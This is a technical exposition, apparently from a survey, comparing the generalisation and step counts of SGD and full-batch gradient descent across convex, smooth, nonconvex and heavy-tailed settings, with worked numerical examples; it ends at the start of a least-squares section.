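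Smooth losses can still have bad minimisers. Feldman found a smooth version of his function with a minimiser whose excess risk is at least 1/128. Plain SGD is protected because two runs stay close together, but a small change to the algorithm can remove this protection. In *Flat Minima and Generalization*, Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2025) studied sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes each gradient at a point a distance r uphill from the current parameters. On some smooth convex losses, this method drives the training loss towards zero but leaves a constant excess risk, for example with a constant r and η of order 1/sqrt(T). Plain SGD reaches an excess risk of order 1/n after n steps on the same class of losses. Schliserman and colleagues note that the known failures of multi-pass SGD and full-batch gradient descent in the standard bounded setting all involve nonsmooth losses.

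The remaining question concerns linear predictors of bounded length, such as the spam filter with the hinge loss. The guarantee for SGD with replacement and projection already rules out rapid overfitting there, so only shuffled passes are in doubt. For these, Vansover-Hager and colleagues quote a weaker bound on the optimisation error from earlier work by Koren and colleagues. If SGD reshuffles the data before every pass, the bound is of order

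`η·sqrt(n) + 1/(ηT)`

At η = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the first term is 1, so this bound does not rule out a bad second pass. With η = 1/n, both terms fall to order 1/sqrt(n) after n^(3/2) steps, or 100 passes over 10,000 emails. Reshuffled SGD on linear predictors is therefore guaranteed to reach the statistical rate in far fewer than n^2 steps. If SGD keeps the same order in every pass, the first term becomes η·sqrt(T), and guaranteeing that rate again takes order n^2 steps.

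## Full-batch gradient descent: fewer steps on some losses, far more on others

On general convex Lipschitz losses, full-batch gradient descent (GD) needs order n^2 steps to reach the statistical rate, while one-pass SGD needs n. When the loss is nonsmooth, a second pass of SGD can hurt generalisation because the parameters can then depend on every training example. GD has this risk from its first step, which already uses all n examples. On smooth losses, GD needs fewer steps than SGD, about sqrt(n) or even log n, because its steps contain no sampling noise and can be much larger. But each GD step takes n gradient evaluations, so one-pass SGD still does less computation.

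### How the average gradient leads GD to a bad model

Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, compared the two methods on convex Lipschitz losses. SGD gets within ε of the best risk after order 1/ε² steps, but GD needs order 1/ε⁴. For every step size η and number of steps T, they found a problem on which GD's expected excess risk is at least of order

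`min{η·sqrt(T) + 1/(ηT), 1}`

Multi-pass SGD has a bound of the same form, but only from the end of its second pass. By the same balance as for SGD, GD needs order n^2 steps to reach the statistical rate, ε = 1/sqrt(n). After only n steps, GD's worst-case excess risk is at least of order n^(−1/4), even with the best step size. For 10,000 examples, n^(−1/4) is 0.1.

In the hard problem, each example is again a long list of random bits. A coordinate is bad if its bit is 0 in every training example. The main part of the loss is the length of the negative part of w, restricted to coordinates where the example has a 1. Lowering w below zero at a bad coordinate therefore does not raise the training loss, but it raises the loss on about half of all new examples.

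Two other parts of the loss steer GD towards the bad coordinates. One is an extremely weak slope that pushes a coordinate up if its bit is 0, and down 2n times as hard if its bit is 1. In the average over n examples, a single 1 outweighs all the 0s, so after the first step only the bad coordinates are above zero. The other part is max{0, w(1), ..., w(d)}, which makes each later step lower the largest coordinate by η. GD therefore lowers the bad coordinates one at a time, each to about −η.

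With η = 0.01, roughly 5,000 steps leave 5,000 bad coordinates at about −0.01. The training loss is still almost zero, but a new example has a 1 on about 2,500 of these coordinates, so its loss is about 0.01·sqrt(2,500) = 0.5, compared with almost zero at w = 0. One-pass SGD avoids this high loss on new examples, as it does in Feldman's problem, because later examples push such coordinates back up.

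The proof shows that n steps of full-batch gradient descent with step size 1/sqrt(n) can leave an excess risk of at least 1/48 (about 0.021) on a 3-Lipschitz loss. One-pass SGD guarantees an excess risk of at most 3/sqrt(n), which falls below 0.021 at about 21,000 examples. The gap between the two methods therefore appears at ordinary sample sizes, but the problem needs at least T·2^(n+5) parameters, where T is the number of gradient descent steps.

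Later constructions need far fewer parameters. Schliserman and colleagues reduced the number to order n^2, about 18 billion for 10,000 examples and 10,000 steps, and made the losses differentiable. Livni reduced it to order n, but the constant in his lower bound is much smaller. For a 4-Lipschitz loss, the bound is never more than about 0.000007, and the guarantee for one-pass SGD falls below that only at about 300 billion examples. With order n parameters, the theorem therefore describes how the risk scales but does not prove that GD does worse than one-pass SGD at any usual sample size.

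Order n^2 steps are also enough, because GD has a stability bound of the same order as SGD's. *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) combines this bound with one on the optimisation error of the last parameter vector. Together, they imply that for L = 1, n = 10,000 and parameters in the unit ball, the excess risk is at most about 0.085 after 100 million steps of size 0.000001.

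### Why a regulariser does not help

A common remedy for overfitting is to add a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the training loss. The exact minimiser of the penalised loss has an excess risk of at most order 1/(λn) + λ, which is of order 1/sqrt(n) when λ = 1/sqrt(n). But GD only approaches this minimiser. When its penalised loss is δ above the minimum, its parameters can be up to sqrt(2δ/λ) away from the minimiser. After T steps δ is of order 1/(λT), so the distance can be of order 1/(λ·sqrt(T)), and with a Lipschitz loss the resulting error on new data can be equally large.

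Amir, Koren and Livni proved that this happens on some problems, where the excess risk is at least of order

`min{1/(λ·sqrt(T)) + λ, 1}`

Reducing both terms to ε again takes order 1/ε⁴ steps. For n = 10,000 and λ = 0.01, the first term is 1 after 10,000 steps and reaches 0.01 only after 100 million. GD has to bring the penalised training loss within about ε² of its minimum to get within ε on new data. Here the error comes from stopping too early, whereas without the penalty it can also come from training too long.

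This result covers one standard schedule of decreasing step sizes. *Never Go Full Batch (in Stochastic Convex Optimization)* (Amir, Carmon and colleagues, 2021) extended the 1/ε⁴ bound to every method whose only information about the training set is its average loss and average gradient. This includes GD with momentum, line search, adaptive step sizes, added noise, or any regulariser chosen without looking at the data. The bound also holds for second-order methods, which use the curvature of the average loss as well.

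The proof adds a gentle slope of size ε along one good coordinate. The best model moves one unit down this slope, which lowers its risk by ε. Every average gradient shows the slope, but it also contains a full unit along a new bad coordinate. To move one unit along the good coordinate, a method has to combine gradients with weights that add up to 1/ε. Even if it spreads the weights evenly over T gradients, each bad coordinate moves by 1/(εT), and together they move by

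`sqrt(T) · 1/(εT) = 1/(ε·sqrt(T))`

This raises the population risk by at least half that amount. The move helps only if 1/(2ε·sqrt(T)) is less than ε, so T must exceed 1/(4ε⁴). For ε = 0.01, no combination of the gradients improves on the starting point before about 25 million steps.

A method could avoid this by guessing the good coordinate, so the proof rotates the whole problem at random. The method can then find the useful directions only from the gradients it has received. The number of parameters is again exponential in n.

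To reach the statistical rate, these methods need order n^2 steps and so order n^3 gradient evaluations, compared with n for one-pass SGD. With 10,000 examples, that means a trillion evaluations instead of 10,000. At a million evaluations per second, GD would take about 12 days and SGD a hundredth of a second.

### The exception when examples outnumber parameters

The lower bounds do not apply if the sample size n grows fast enough with the number of parameters d. Carmon and colleagues show that, for parameters in the unit ball, every accurate minimiser of the training loss has an excess risk of at most about d/n + 1/sqrt(n). Order n steps of GD are enough to find one, so when d is at most sqrt(n), GD reaches the statistical rate in about n steps, up to logarithmic factors. With 10,000 examples, this covers models with up to 100 parameters. A model with 1,000 parameters would need a million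 examples to meet the condition.

Livni proved that GD can do as badly as this bound allows. When GD takes at most order n^(3/2) steps of size 1/sqrt(T), its worst-case excess risk is of order d/n + 1/sqrt(n), no better than the worst minimiser's. He left open whether smaller steps would help when d is below n.

### Sometimes every minimiser fails

Unlike Feldman's problem, the 2026 problem of Burla and Livni has no good minimiser to find.

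The parameters in their problem have two parts. Each example's loss pulls the first part towards a vector that identifies the example, so the average training loss pulls it towards a record of the whole training set. Another term finds the possible training set whose record matches best, and lowers the loss if the second part points along a direction that no example in that set lists. The loss also includes Feldman's function, for which this direction fits the training data but fails on new data, and a small quadratic penalty that makes the minimiser unique.

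A method that minimises the training loss accurately enough must therefore fail on this problem. GD does so if it trains for too long, even when it projects its parameters back into the unit ball after each step. Once ηT exceeds sqrt(n), Burla and Livni prove a worst-case excess risk of at least order

`min{sqrt(ηT/n^(3/2)), 1}`

If the steps are small enough to make the corner term negligible, the upper bound is of order ηT/n. Ignoring constants, for 10,000 examples both bounds are 0.01 at ηT = 100. The lower and upper bounds are 0.03 and 0.1 at ηT = 1,000, and 0.1 and 1 at ηT = 10,000. Amir, Koren and Livni's earlier lower bound of this kind applied only when ηT was above 2^(2n). The new lower bound, which does not apply to smooth losses, shows that n^2 small steps are safe only if GD then stops or its step size shrinks further.

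### Linear predictors need about n steps

For linear predictors such as the spam filter, the gap bound over a ball again implies that about n steps are enough if GD projects its weights into that ball. In *Thinking Outside the Ball*, Amir and colleagues proved that GD also achieves this without projection, up to logarithmic factors.

As with SGD, the difficulty is that the weights can grow. The proof therefore uses balls centred on points of the path that GD would take on the population risk, rather than a ball centred on zero. Nobody can compute this path, but it doesn't depend on the training set, so the gap bound of 2LK/sqrt(n) holds for a ball of any radius K around each point.

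It remains to show that GD stays close to the path. At a fixed point, the average gradient on n examples differs from the population gradient by order L/sqrt(n). Over T steps, this sampling error and the effect of corners can move GD away from the path by at most order

`ηLT/sqrt(n) + ηL·sqrt(T)`

up to logarithmic factors. With L = 1, η = 0.01 and n = T = 10,000, each term is 1. The radius K therefore stays roughly constant as n grows, and the gap is of order 1/sqrt(n).

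GD thus needs about as many steps as SGD on nonsmooth linear problems, but n times as many gradient evaluations.

### About sqrt(n) steps on smooth losses

Smoothness reduces GD's step count much further. SGD needs order n steps because the noise from using one example at a time limits its step size to about 1/sqrt(n). GD has no such noise, so it can use a constant step size η of up to 1/β. After T steps, its optimisation error is at most D²/(2ηT).

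The stability bound on the gap is the same as for SGD, because a swapped email makes up 1/n of every average gradient. The excess risk of the last parameter vector is therefore at most

`D²/(2ηT) + 2L²ηT/n`

The two terms again balance when ηT is of order sqrt(n), but at a constant η this takes only about sqrt(n) steps. For the logistic loss on emails whose feature vectors have length at most 1, β = 1/4, so η can be 4. With L = D = 1 and n = 10,000, 13 steps give a bound of about 0.02, the same as 10,000 steps of with-replacement SGD. But those 13 GD steps take 130,000 gradient evaluations. In general, GD takes on the order of n^(3/2) evaluations to reach the statistical rate, compared with n for SGD.

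*Beyond Lipschitz* (Nikolakakis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2022) reached the same count of sqrt(n) steps without assuming bounded gradients. Zhang and colleagues' lower bound for SGD also holds for GD, so the balance at sqrt(n) steps is tight for unconstrained GD with a constant step size.

GD loses its advantage in steps if the model can fit every example perfectly and the aim is the faster 1/n rate. The guarantee of Nikolakakis and colleagues then requires order n steps of GD, the same number as Lei and Ying's guarantee for SGD. At a constant step size, the optimisation error of GD falls only like 1/T after T steps, so reducing it to 1/n takes order n steps.

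The step count also grows with β. If we smooth a nonsmooth loss so that β = sqrt(n), the step size can be at most 1/sqrt(n), and GD needs order n steps for the step size times the number of steps to reach sqrt(n). This is far fewer than n^2, but it doesn't contradict the lower bound in *Never Go Full Batch*, because smoothing each example's loss requires access to the individual losses, which the methods covered by that bound don't have.

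### About log n steps with strong convexity

If the training loss is smooth and also γ-strongly convex, each GD step reduces the optimisation error by a constant factor. Nikolakakis and colleagues obtain an excess risk of order sqrt(log n)/n after

`T = (β/γ + 1)·log(n)/2`

steps, while the comparable guarantee for SGD takes order n steps to reach 1/n. For n = 10,000 and β/γ = 10, GD needs about 51 steps, or 510,000 gradient evaluations. The factor β/γ can be large, particularly if the strong convexity comes from a weak penalty. With β/γ = 1,000, the formula gives about 4,600 steps.

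Under strong convexity, the two methods also come close in computation. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives the number of single-example gradient evaluations needed to bring the training loss within ε of its minimum as proportional to n·log(1/ε) for GD and 1/ε for SGD. Ignoring constants, at ε = 1/n GD needs n·log n evaluations and SGD needs n, a difference of only a logarithmic factor. At ε = 1/n², GD needs far fewer, 2n·log n against n², which for 10,000 examples is about 184,000 against 100 million. But if the statistical error shrinks only as 1/n, the extra accuracy in training loss is of little use on new data.

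### Steps and gradient evaluations rank the methods differently

The table compares GD with one-pass SGD for convex Lipschitz losses, and with the SGD guarantees above for the other losses. It omits constants and, except in the last row, logarithmic factors.

| Loss | Target risk | SGD steps and evaluations | GD steps | GD evaluations | GD evaluations, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General convex Lipschitz | 1/sqrt(n) | n | n^2 | n^3 | 1 trillion |
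| Linear predictor, nonsmooth | 1/sqrt(n) | n | n | n^2 | 100 million |
| Smooth convex | 1/sqrt(n) | n | sqrt(n) | n^(3/2) | 1 million |
| Smooth convex, perfect fit | 1/n | n | n | n^2 | 100 million |
| Smooth, strongly convex | about 1/n | n | log n | n·log n | 92,000 |

SGD takes 10,000 evaluations in every row, so it does less computation than GD. But GD takes fewer steps on smooth convex losses without a perfect fit and on strongly convex losses. The table covers only cases where SGD reaches the target in about one pass, which it cannot always do in least-squares regression. GD can also learn from fewer examples than SGD on some nonconvex problems, as *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) finds for targets that depend on a single direction.

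Whether the number of steps or the number of gradient evaluations matters more depends on the hardware. Nikolakakis and colleagues point out that a computer can evaluate the n gradients of a GD step in parallel, whereas SGD has to finish each step before starting the next. With 10,000 processors and no communication delays, the 13 GD steps for the logistic filter would take about as long as 13 of the 10,000 steps that SGD needs. On a general nonsmooth loss, the same machine would still have to run on the order of 100 million GD steps one after another.

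## Stopping at n^(2/3) steps: the claim that generalisation costs nothing extra

A short run of with-replacement SGD leaves most of the training set unused, whereas full-batch gradient descent uses all n examples in its first step. Lei's guarantee for n^(2/3) steps relies on this fact, which limits the generalisation gap even if the loss is neither convex nor smooth. The claim of "no additional cost" is correct for the number of steps, but reaching a given accuracy this way takes many more examples than one-pass SGD needs.

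### Examples that SGD never draws

The usual comparison is between two runs whose training sets differ only in email 17. The runs return the same model if they never draw that email. The chance that they draw it in T steps is at most T/n, which is 4.6% for 464 steps and 10,000 emails.

Suppose that in the runs that do draw email 17, the returned model has an expected loss of at most B on any example. Swapping the email then changes the expected loss by at most

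`2B · T/n`

This is a uniform stability bound, so it also bounds the expected generalisation gap. Hardt and colleagues had used the same idea for the first part of a run, which they called the "burn-in period", and then tracked how fast the runs separate. Lei omits the tracking and allows the runs to differ by any amount once they have drawn the email.

The bound therefore holds for any algorithm whose output depends only on the examples it has drawn, such as Adam or AdaGrad-Norm, which shrinks its steps according to the gradients so far. It does not cover methods such as SVRG, which regularly compute a gradient over the whole training set. Projecting the final model into a ball is enough to guarantee a finite B.

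The bound does not depend on the step size, so taking smaller steps cannot improve it. At T = n the bound is 2B, which is uninformative.

### Convex losses: an excess risk of n^(−1/3)

For a convex L-Lipschitz loss, adding the classical optimisation bound gives an excess risk of at most

`LD/sqrt(T) + 2BT/n`

Ignoring constants, the two terms are equal when T^(3/2) = n, which gives Lei's n^(2/3) steps and n^(−1/3) rate. For 10,000 emails, that is a bound of about 0.046 after 464 steps. With the constants for the hinge loss and weights in the unit ball (L = D = 1 and B = 2), the best choice is about 116 steps, and the bound is larger, at 0.14.

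The earlier stability bound for nonsmooth losses, which takes n^2 steps to reach the statistical rate, needs order n^(4/3) steps to reach n^(−1/3), or about 215,000 steps for 10,000 emails. Lei's argument is a large improvement at this accuracy, but the gap term dominates Lei's bound beyond n^(2/3) steps. For general nonsmooth losses, neither bound falls below about 0.046 between 464 and 215,000 steps.

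A small change to the one-pass proof gives the same count. In 464 draws from 10,000 emails, about 453 emails are new and 11 are repeats. The gradient on a new email is an unbiased estimate of the population gradient, as in the first pass, and each repeat adds at most a constant to the sum of errors. The average chance of a repeat over the run is about T/(2n), so the bound is again of order 1/sqrt(T) + T/n. If SGD skips the repeats, the second term disappears, because the run is then one-pass SGD on 453 emails, with a guarantee of 0.047 including constants.

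### Nonconvex losses: small gradients instead of low risk

A nonconvex loss can have several local minima of different depths, and SGD may end up in a shallow one however much data it has. Its excess risk therefore may not approach zero. Finding the global minimum is NP-hard in general, so theorists usually aim for a point where the population risk has a small gradient norm, ‖∇F(w)‖. Such a point may be a poor local minimum or a saddle point, so a small gradient is a much weaker guarantee than low excess risk.

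The gradient norm splits in the same way as the excess risk:

`E‖∇F(w)‖ ≤ E‖∇F_S(w)‖ + E‖∇F(w) − ∇F_S(w)‖`

The first term on the right measures optimisation and the second measures generalisation. For a β-smooth loss whose gradients have length at most G, a step of size η changes the training loss on average by at most

`−η‖∇F_S(w_t)‖² + βη²G²/2`

The training loss cannot fall below zero, so the decreases over the whole run can exceed the increases by at most the initial loss, F_S(w_1). Summing over T steps and dividing by ηT bounds the average squared gradient by

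`F_S(w_1)/(ηT) + βηG²/2`

If η is of order 1/sqrt(T), this bound is too, so the gradient norm is of order T^(−1/4). The bound applies to the average over steps, so Lei returns the parameters from a randomly chosen step. Averaging the parameters, as in the convex case, could give a point between two minima where the loss is higher than at either.

Bounding the generalisation term requires a new version of stability. Lei calls an algorithm ε-uniformly stable in gradients if swapping one training example changes the gradient on any test example by a root-mean-square amount of at most ε. The gradient changes only if SGD draws the swapped example, and then by at most 2G. SGD draws that example with probability at most T/n, so the mean square change is at most 4G²T/n, and ε = 2G·sqrt(T/n).

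The two-line proof that links stability to the generalisation gap does not work here, because the length of an average gradient is not the average of the lengths. Lei instead compares, for each i, the population gradient with the gradient on z_i at a model trained with z_i swapped out. Each of these n differences averages to zero. Any two of them are nearly uncorrelated, because swapping one example hardly affects the other difference. Their average is therefore at most about σ/sqrt(n) + 2ε, where σ² is the variance of the gradients. Undoing the swaps adds another 2ε, so that

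`E‖∇F(w) − ∇F_S(w)‖ ≤ 4ε + σ/sqrt(n)`

Ignoring constants, the gradient norm is then at most sqrt(T/n) + T^(−1/4). The two terms are equal at T = n^(2/3), as in the convex case, but each is now n^(−1/6). For 10,000 examples, each term is about 0.22 after 464 steps.

With constants included, the bound is weak at this sample size. If G = σ = 1, β = 1/2 and the initial loss is 1, the best number of steps is about 12 and the bound is about 0.82, but the gradient's length can never exceed 1. The result's advantage is that it doesn't depend on the number of parameters d. Earlier bounds on the gap between population and training gradients over a whole ball are of order sqrt(d/n), ignoring logarithms, which is 10 for a million parameters and 10,000 examples.

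### Corners and the Moreau envelope

For a nonconvex loss with corners, even the gradient norm is a poor measure. One example is F(w) = |w² − 1|, a one-dimensional version of the loss in robust phase retrieval, where the task is to recover a signal from the sizes of its measurements. This loss has a minimum at w = 1, but the slope is still about 2 at w = 1.01 and does not approach zero as SGD gets closer to the minimum.

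This loss is ρ-weakly convex, which means that adding (ρ/2)‖w‖² makes it convex. Here ρ = 2. For such losses, Lei uses the gradient of the Moreau envelope, a smoothed version of F:

`F_env(w) = min over v of { F(v) + ρ‖v − w‖² }`

The gradient of the envelope is 2ρ(w − v̂), where v̂ is the point that attains the minimum. It is small when w is close to a nearly stationary point v̂. In the example, the best v at w = 1.01 is 1, so the envelope's gradient is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. SGD runs as usual and does not need to compute the envelope.

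The sampling argument now applies to the parameters. If the models have average length at most R when SGD draws the swapped example, the expected distance between the two runs is at most 2RT/n. The minimisation inside the envelope can use either the training risk or the population risk, and stability keeps the two minimum values close. The objective is strongly convex in v, so if the values differ by δ, the minimisers can be a distance of order sqrt(δ/ρ) apart, and T/n again becomes sqrt(T/n). Davis and Drusvyatskiy's optimisation bound is again of order T^(−1/4), so the result is also n^(−1/6) after n^(2/3) steps.

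### The extra cost is in examples

At T = n^(2/3), all three bounds on new data have the same order as the optimisation bounds, so they satisfy the weaker reading of "no added cost". The same is true of any shorter run, so n^(2/3) is only the longest run for which this argument shows that the orders match.

The n^(−1/3) rate for convex losses is also the best possible after n^(2/3) steps, because SGD has then seen at most n^(2/3) examples. A full pass over fresh examples improves the rate to n^(−1/2). It also helps with smooth nonconvex losses, where it gives a population gradient norm of order n^(−1/4), because the calculation that bounded the training gradient also works for the population gradient if every example is new.

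It is easier to see the cost by fixing the accuracy ε and asking how many steps and examples each method needs. Ignoring constants:

| Target | Steps for optimisation alone | Examples for Lei's bound | Examples for one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess risk ε, convex loss | 1/ε² | 1/ε³ | 1/ε² |
| Gradient norm ε, smooth nonconvex loss | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε⁴ |

Both methods take 10,000 steps to reach a gradient norm of 0.1, but Lei's bound requires a million examples and one pass requires only 10,000. Going from optimisation to generalisation adds no steps, but here it requires 100 times as much data. "No additional cost" is therefore misleading, because the usual problem is to get the most out of a fixed training set.

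Lei acknowledges that the stability bound is useful only if T is much smaller than n, and that one-pass SGD has better rates. Lei defends the analysis by pointing out that with-replacement SGD can repeat examples even in a short run, so there is still a generalisation gap to control. But the repeats are so few that one can easily skip them. The case T > n is harder, and Lei leaves it open for nonconvex losses.

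### Training for more than n steps on a nonconvex loss

Hardt and colleagues already had a nonconvex bound that allows several passes, but it requires very small steps. On a nonconvex β-smooth loss, a shared step of size η can multiply the distance between two runs by 1 + βη. Over many steps, the factors multiply to about exp(β Σ η_t), which is astronomically large for ordinary step sizes. With η_t = c/t, the sum grows only like c·log T, so the distance grows like a power of T. Combining this with the burn-in argument gives a generalisation gap of order

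`T^(βc/(βc+1)) / n`

With β = c = L = 1 and losses between 0 and 1, their full bound for 10,000 examples is about 0.028 after one pass and 0.28 after 100 passes.

With steps of size 1/t, SGD hardly moves, because the step sizes add up to only about 10 after 10,000 steps and 19 after 100 million. The training guarantee is therefore weak. The calculation above bounds the average squared gradient by a constant divided by the sum of the step sizes. This bound is of order 1/log T, so going from 10,000 to 100 million steps only halves it. Lei therefore argues that balancing the gap bound against the optimisation error cannot give a useful result in a reasonable number of steps.

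Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, made some progress on the case T > n. In their experiment on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, learned faster and performed better with steps that decay like 1/sqrt(t) than with steps that decay like 1/t. Their theorem allows the larger steps for networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^H. In these networks, only the direction of the weights affects the predicted class. For H = 3, a step of size η changes the direction as much as a step of size η‖w‖ would if the weights had length 1. With noisy labels, the loss cannot fall to zero, and the updates keep shrinking the weights. A step of 1/sqrt(t) can therefore affect the direction like a step of 1/t, which is small enough for a stability proof of the earlier kind.

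This bounds the gap in loss over several passes, and Ma and colleagues also prove that training converges faster than 1/t, where t is the number of steps. But the theorem assumes that the training loss, with the weights rescaled to length 1, never falls below half the lowest achievable population loss, so it does not cover a network that fits its noisy labels perfectly.

SGD can also take more than n steps if the bound is allowed to depend on the number of parameters, d. Tong, Ikeda and Kawasumi (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for SGD under β-Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise*, bound the difference between training and population gradients everywhere SGD can travel. This region grows as SGD travels further, so the step sizes should add up to order sqrt(n/d). The average squared population gradient is then of order sqrt(d/n), apart from logarithmic and tail factors. With a constant step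 size of sqrt(n/d)/T, where T is the number of steps, this holds for any T from order n/d upwards, including many passes over the data.

For 100 parameters and 10,000 examples, sqrt(d/n) is 0.1, which corresponds to a gradient norm of about 0.32. One pass over fresh examples gives a gradient norm of 0.1 when the gradients are bounded. The tail factor is also large, at about 890 for noise with roughly lognormal tails, 10,000 steps and a 10% chance of failure. The theorem shows that long training need not ruin the rate, but it gives no reason to prefer it.

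### When the gradient noise disappears near a solution

Rates improve if every example's gradient shrinks along with the average one. Under the strong growth condition, there is a constant ρ such that

`(1/n) Σ ‖∇f(w; z_i)‖² ≤ ρ‖∇F_S(w)‖²`

This ρ is unrelated to weak convexity. Wherever the average gradient is zero, the gradient on every training example must also be zero, which is typical of a model that fits all its data. The squared hinge loss satisfies a condition of this kind if a linear classifier can separate the classes and the data take finitely many values.

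If strong growth holds on the training set, SGD can use a constant step size of 1/(ρβ), and the average squared training gradient is at most 2ρβF_S(w_1)/T. The training gradient norm therefore falls like T^(−1/2) instead of T^(−1/4). Lei's sampling bound is still sqrt(T/n), so the two terms balance at T = sqrt(n), where both are n^(−1/4). For 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, this gives a bound of 0.1 after 100 steps. If strong growth also holds for the population, a full pass over fresh examples again does better, because the same calculation gives n^(−1/2), or 0.01.

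### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

To get from small gradients back to excess risk, we need an assumption that rules out bad stationary points. The usual one is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. For some μ > 0 and every w,

`F(w) − F(w★) ≤ ‖∇F(w)‖²/(2μ)`

The risk may be nonconvex and have many minimisers, but it must be at its lowest value wherever its gradient is zero. With μ = 1, a gradient norm of 0.1 then means an excess risk of at most 0.005. *Algorithmic Stability I* (2026) points out that this only replaces the last step of the argument. The algorithm's stability still needs a separate proof.

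With fresh examples, one pass is enough for a rate of about 1/n. *Why Does Multi-Epoch Training Help?* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2021) shows this for a nonconvex squared loss. Each step of size η multiplies the excess risk by about 1 − ημ and adds noise of order η². After n steps of size about (log n)/(μn), the initial error is negligible and the noise leaves an excess risk of order (log n)/n. If both the training risk and the population risk satisfy the PL condition, Tong and colleagues reach a rate of d/n, up to logarithmic and tail factors, after order n steps using sampling with replacement.

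Xu and colleagues then consider more passes, assuming that the best model has zero risk and that only a few training examples have large errors after the first pass. Under these assumptions, continuing for about n^2 steps of size 1/n^2 lowers the risk bound to about 1/n^2, ignoring logarithms. For 10,000 examples, lowering the bound from about 10^(−4) to 10^(−8) takes about 10,000 passes.

But their own assumptions allow a much better bound for a single pass. Their loss is half the squared prediction error, and the gradient of the prediction has length at most G. The average squared gradient of the loss is therefore at most 2G²F(w), which vanishes as the risk goes to zero. If we use this in place of constant noise, a step on a fresh example with η = μ/(βG²) multiplies the expected risk by at most

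`1 − μ²/(βG²)`

where β is now the smoothness of the population risk. If this factor is 0.99, a pass over 10,000 examples multiplies the risk by about 10^(−44). The apparent benefit of n^2 steps therefore comes from a loose bound on the first pass. It doesn't explain why extra passes help real networks.

Zhu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Stability and Sharper Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n^2)*, also arrive at order n^2 steps, for smooth, strongly convex losses with F(w★) of order 1/n. Their bound on gradient stability contains the square root of the optimisation error. For that square root to be of order 1/n, the optimisation error must be of order 1/n^2, which takes order n^2 steps because the error falls only like 1/T when gradient noise is constant. The excess risk is then of order 1/n^2 with high probability, up to logarithmic factors. These factors are large enough to raise 10^(−8)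 to about 0.005 for 10,000 examples and a 10% chance of failure.

Here too, n^2 steps are more than SGD needs if an average guarantee is enough. For a nonnegative β-smooth loss, examples with small losses have small gradients, so the noise near w★ is only of order F(w★). One pass with step size 2(log n)/(μn) then has an expected excess risk of at most

`[F(w_1) − F(w★)]/n² + 2β²(log n)F(w★)/(μ²n)`

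once n is large enough. With F(w★) of order 1/n, this is of order (log n)/n². The proof uses the PL condition rather than strong convexity, so it covers nonconvex losses too. The result of Zhu and colleagues is still stronger in two respects: it covers reused examples, and it holds for nearly all training sets.

### Heavy-tailed gradients

The sampling argument also applies when gradients are occasionally enormous. Some studies of neural networks have found gradient noise with such heavy tails that a model with infinite variance fits it better than a Gaussian one, though others dispute this. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, assume only that the p-th moment of the noise is finite, for some p between 1 and 2:

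`E‖∇f(w; z) − ∇F(w)‖^p ≤ σ^p`

For p = 2 this is bounded variance, and for p < 2 the variance can be infinite.

They first extend Lei's link between stability and generalisation. The sampling error σ/sqrt(n) becomes order σ·n^(−(p−1)/p), which for p = 1.5 and n = 10,000 is about 0.046σ instead of 0.01σ. To prove this, they truncate each example's deviation from the population gradient at length τ. The part below the cutoff has finite variance and averages out in the usual way, while the average size of the part above it is at most of order τ^(1−p). Choosing τ to make the two resulting errors equal gives the rate.

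Chen and colleagues then apply this to clipped SGD, which shortens any gradient longer than a threshold γ to length γ. Each step moves the parameters by at most ηγ, so two runs can end up at most 2ηγT apart, and they differ at all with probability at most T/n. For a smooth loss, and ignoring constants, the population gradient norm is then at most

`1/sqrt(ηT) + γ^(1−p) + sqrt(ηγ^(2−p)) + γηT·sqrt(T/n)`

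plus the sampling error. The first three terms bound the training gradient. They measure the distance still to cover, the bias from clipping and the noise that remains after clipping. The last term is the generalisation cost.

For a fixed T, the best η and γ make the first three terms equal, at

`T^(−(p−1)/(3p−2))`

Chen and colleagues choose T of order n^(1/3). With these values of η and γ, the last term has the same order, and the sampling error is smaller. The bound on new data again equals the optimisation bound at that T, so this result also satisfies the weaker reading.

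It is even further from what one pass achieves. For 10,000 examples, T is about 22:

| Moment p | Gradient norm after n^(1/3) steps | After one pass over fresh examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.54 | 0.16 |

These figures ignore constants, and the one-pass column assumes that the population gradients satisfy the same moment bound. For p = 2, the rate is n^(−1/12), compared with Lei's n^(−1/6). The run must be shorter because Lei assumes a fixed bound on the gradients at the returned model, while Chen and colleagues allow them to grow with the distance SGD has travelled. Guaranteeing a gradient norm of 0.1 this way takes 10,000 steps, the same number as optimisation alone, but requires a trillion examples.

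Their bound is better for normalised SGD, which averages the gradients of a small batch and then rescales the result to length 1. For p = 2, the bound's terms balance at n^(1/4) steps with n^(1/4) examples each, where the gradient norm is n^(−1/8). With 10,000 examples, that is ten steps on ten examples each and a norm of about 0.32, so at least 9,900 examples go unused.

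## Least-squares regression: when one pass is too few

In least-squares regression, one pass of SGD over the training set can be too short. On some problems, the number of steps that gives the lowest error on new data grows like n raised to a power greater than 1, where n is the number of samples. The power depends on how fast the eigenvalues of the data covariance decay and how much of the target lies in the directions with small eigenvalues.

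### Directions that SGD learns slowly

Suppose we want to recover a curve from n noisy measurements of its height at random positions. The features x of a position are the heights of a series of waves there, numbered by increasing frequency. The model predicts the height as ⟨w, x⟩, so w holds one weight per wave, and the loss is half the squared error:

`f(w; z) = (⟨w, x⟩ − y)²/2`

The eigenvectors of the features' covariance matrix are uncorrelated directions in feature space, and each eigenvalue λ_i is the average squared size of the features along direction i. Here each direction is one wave. People often scale down the high-frequency waves so that the model prefers smooth curves. If we scale wave i by i^(−a/2), its eigenvalue is i^(−a), where the exponent a > 1 determines how fast the eigenvalues decay.

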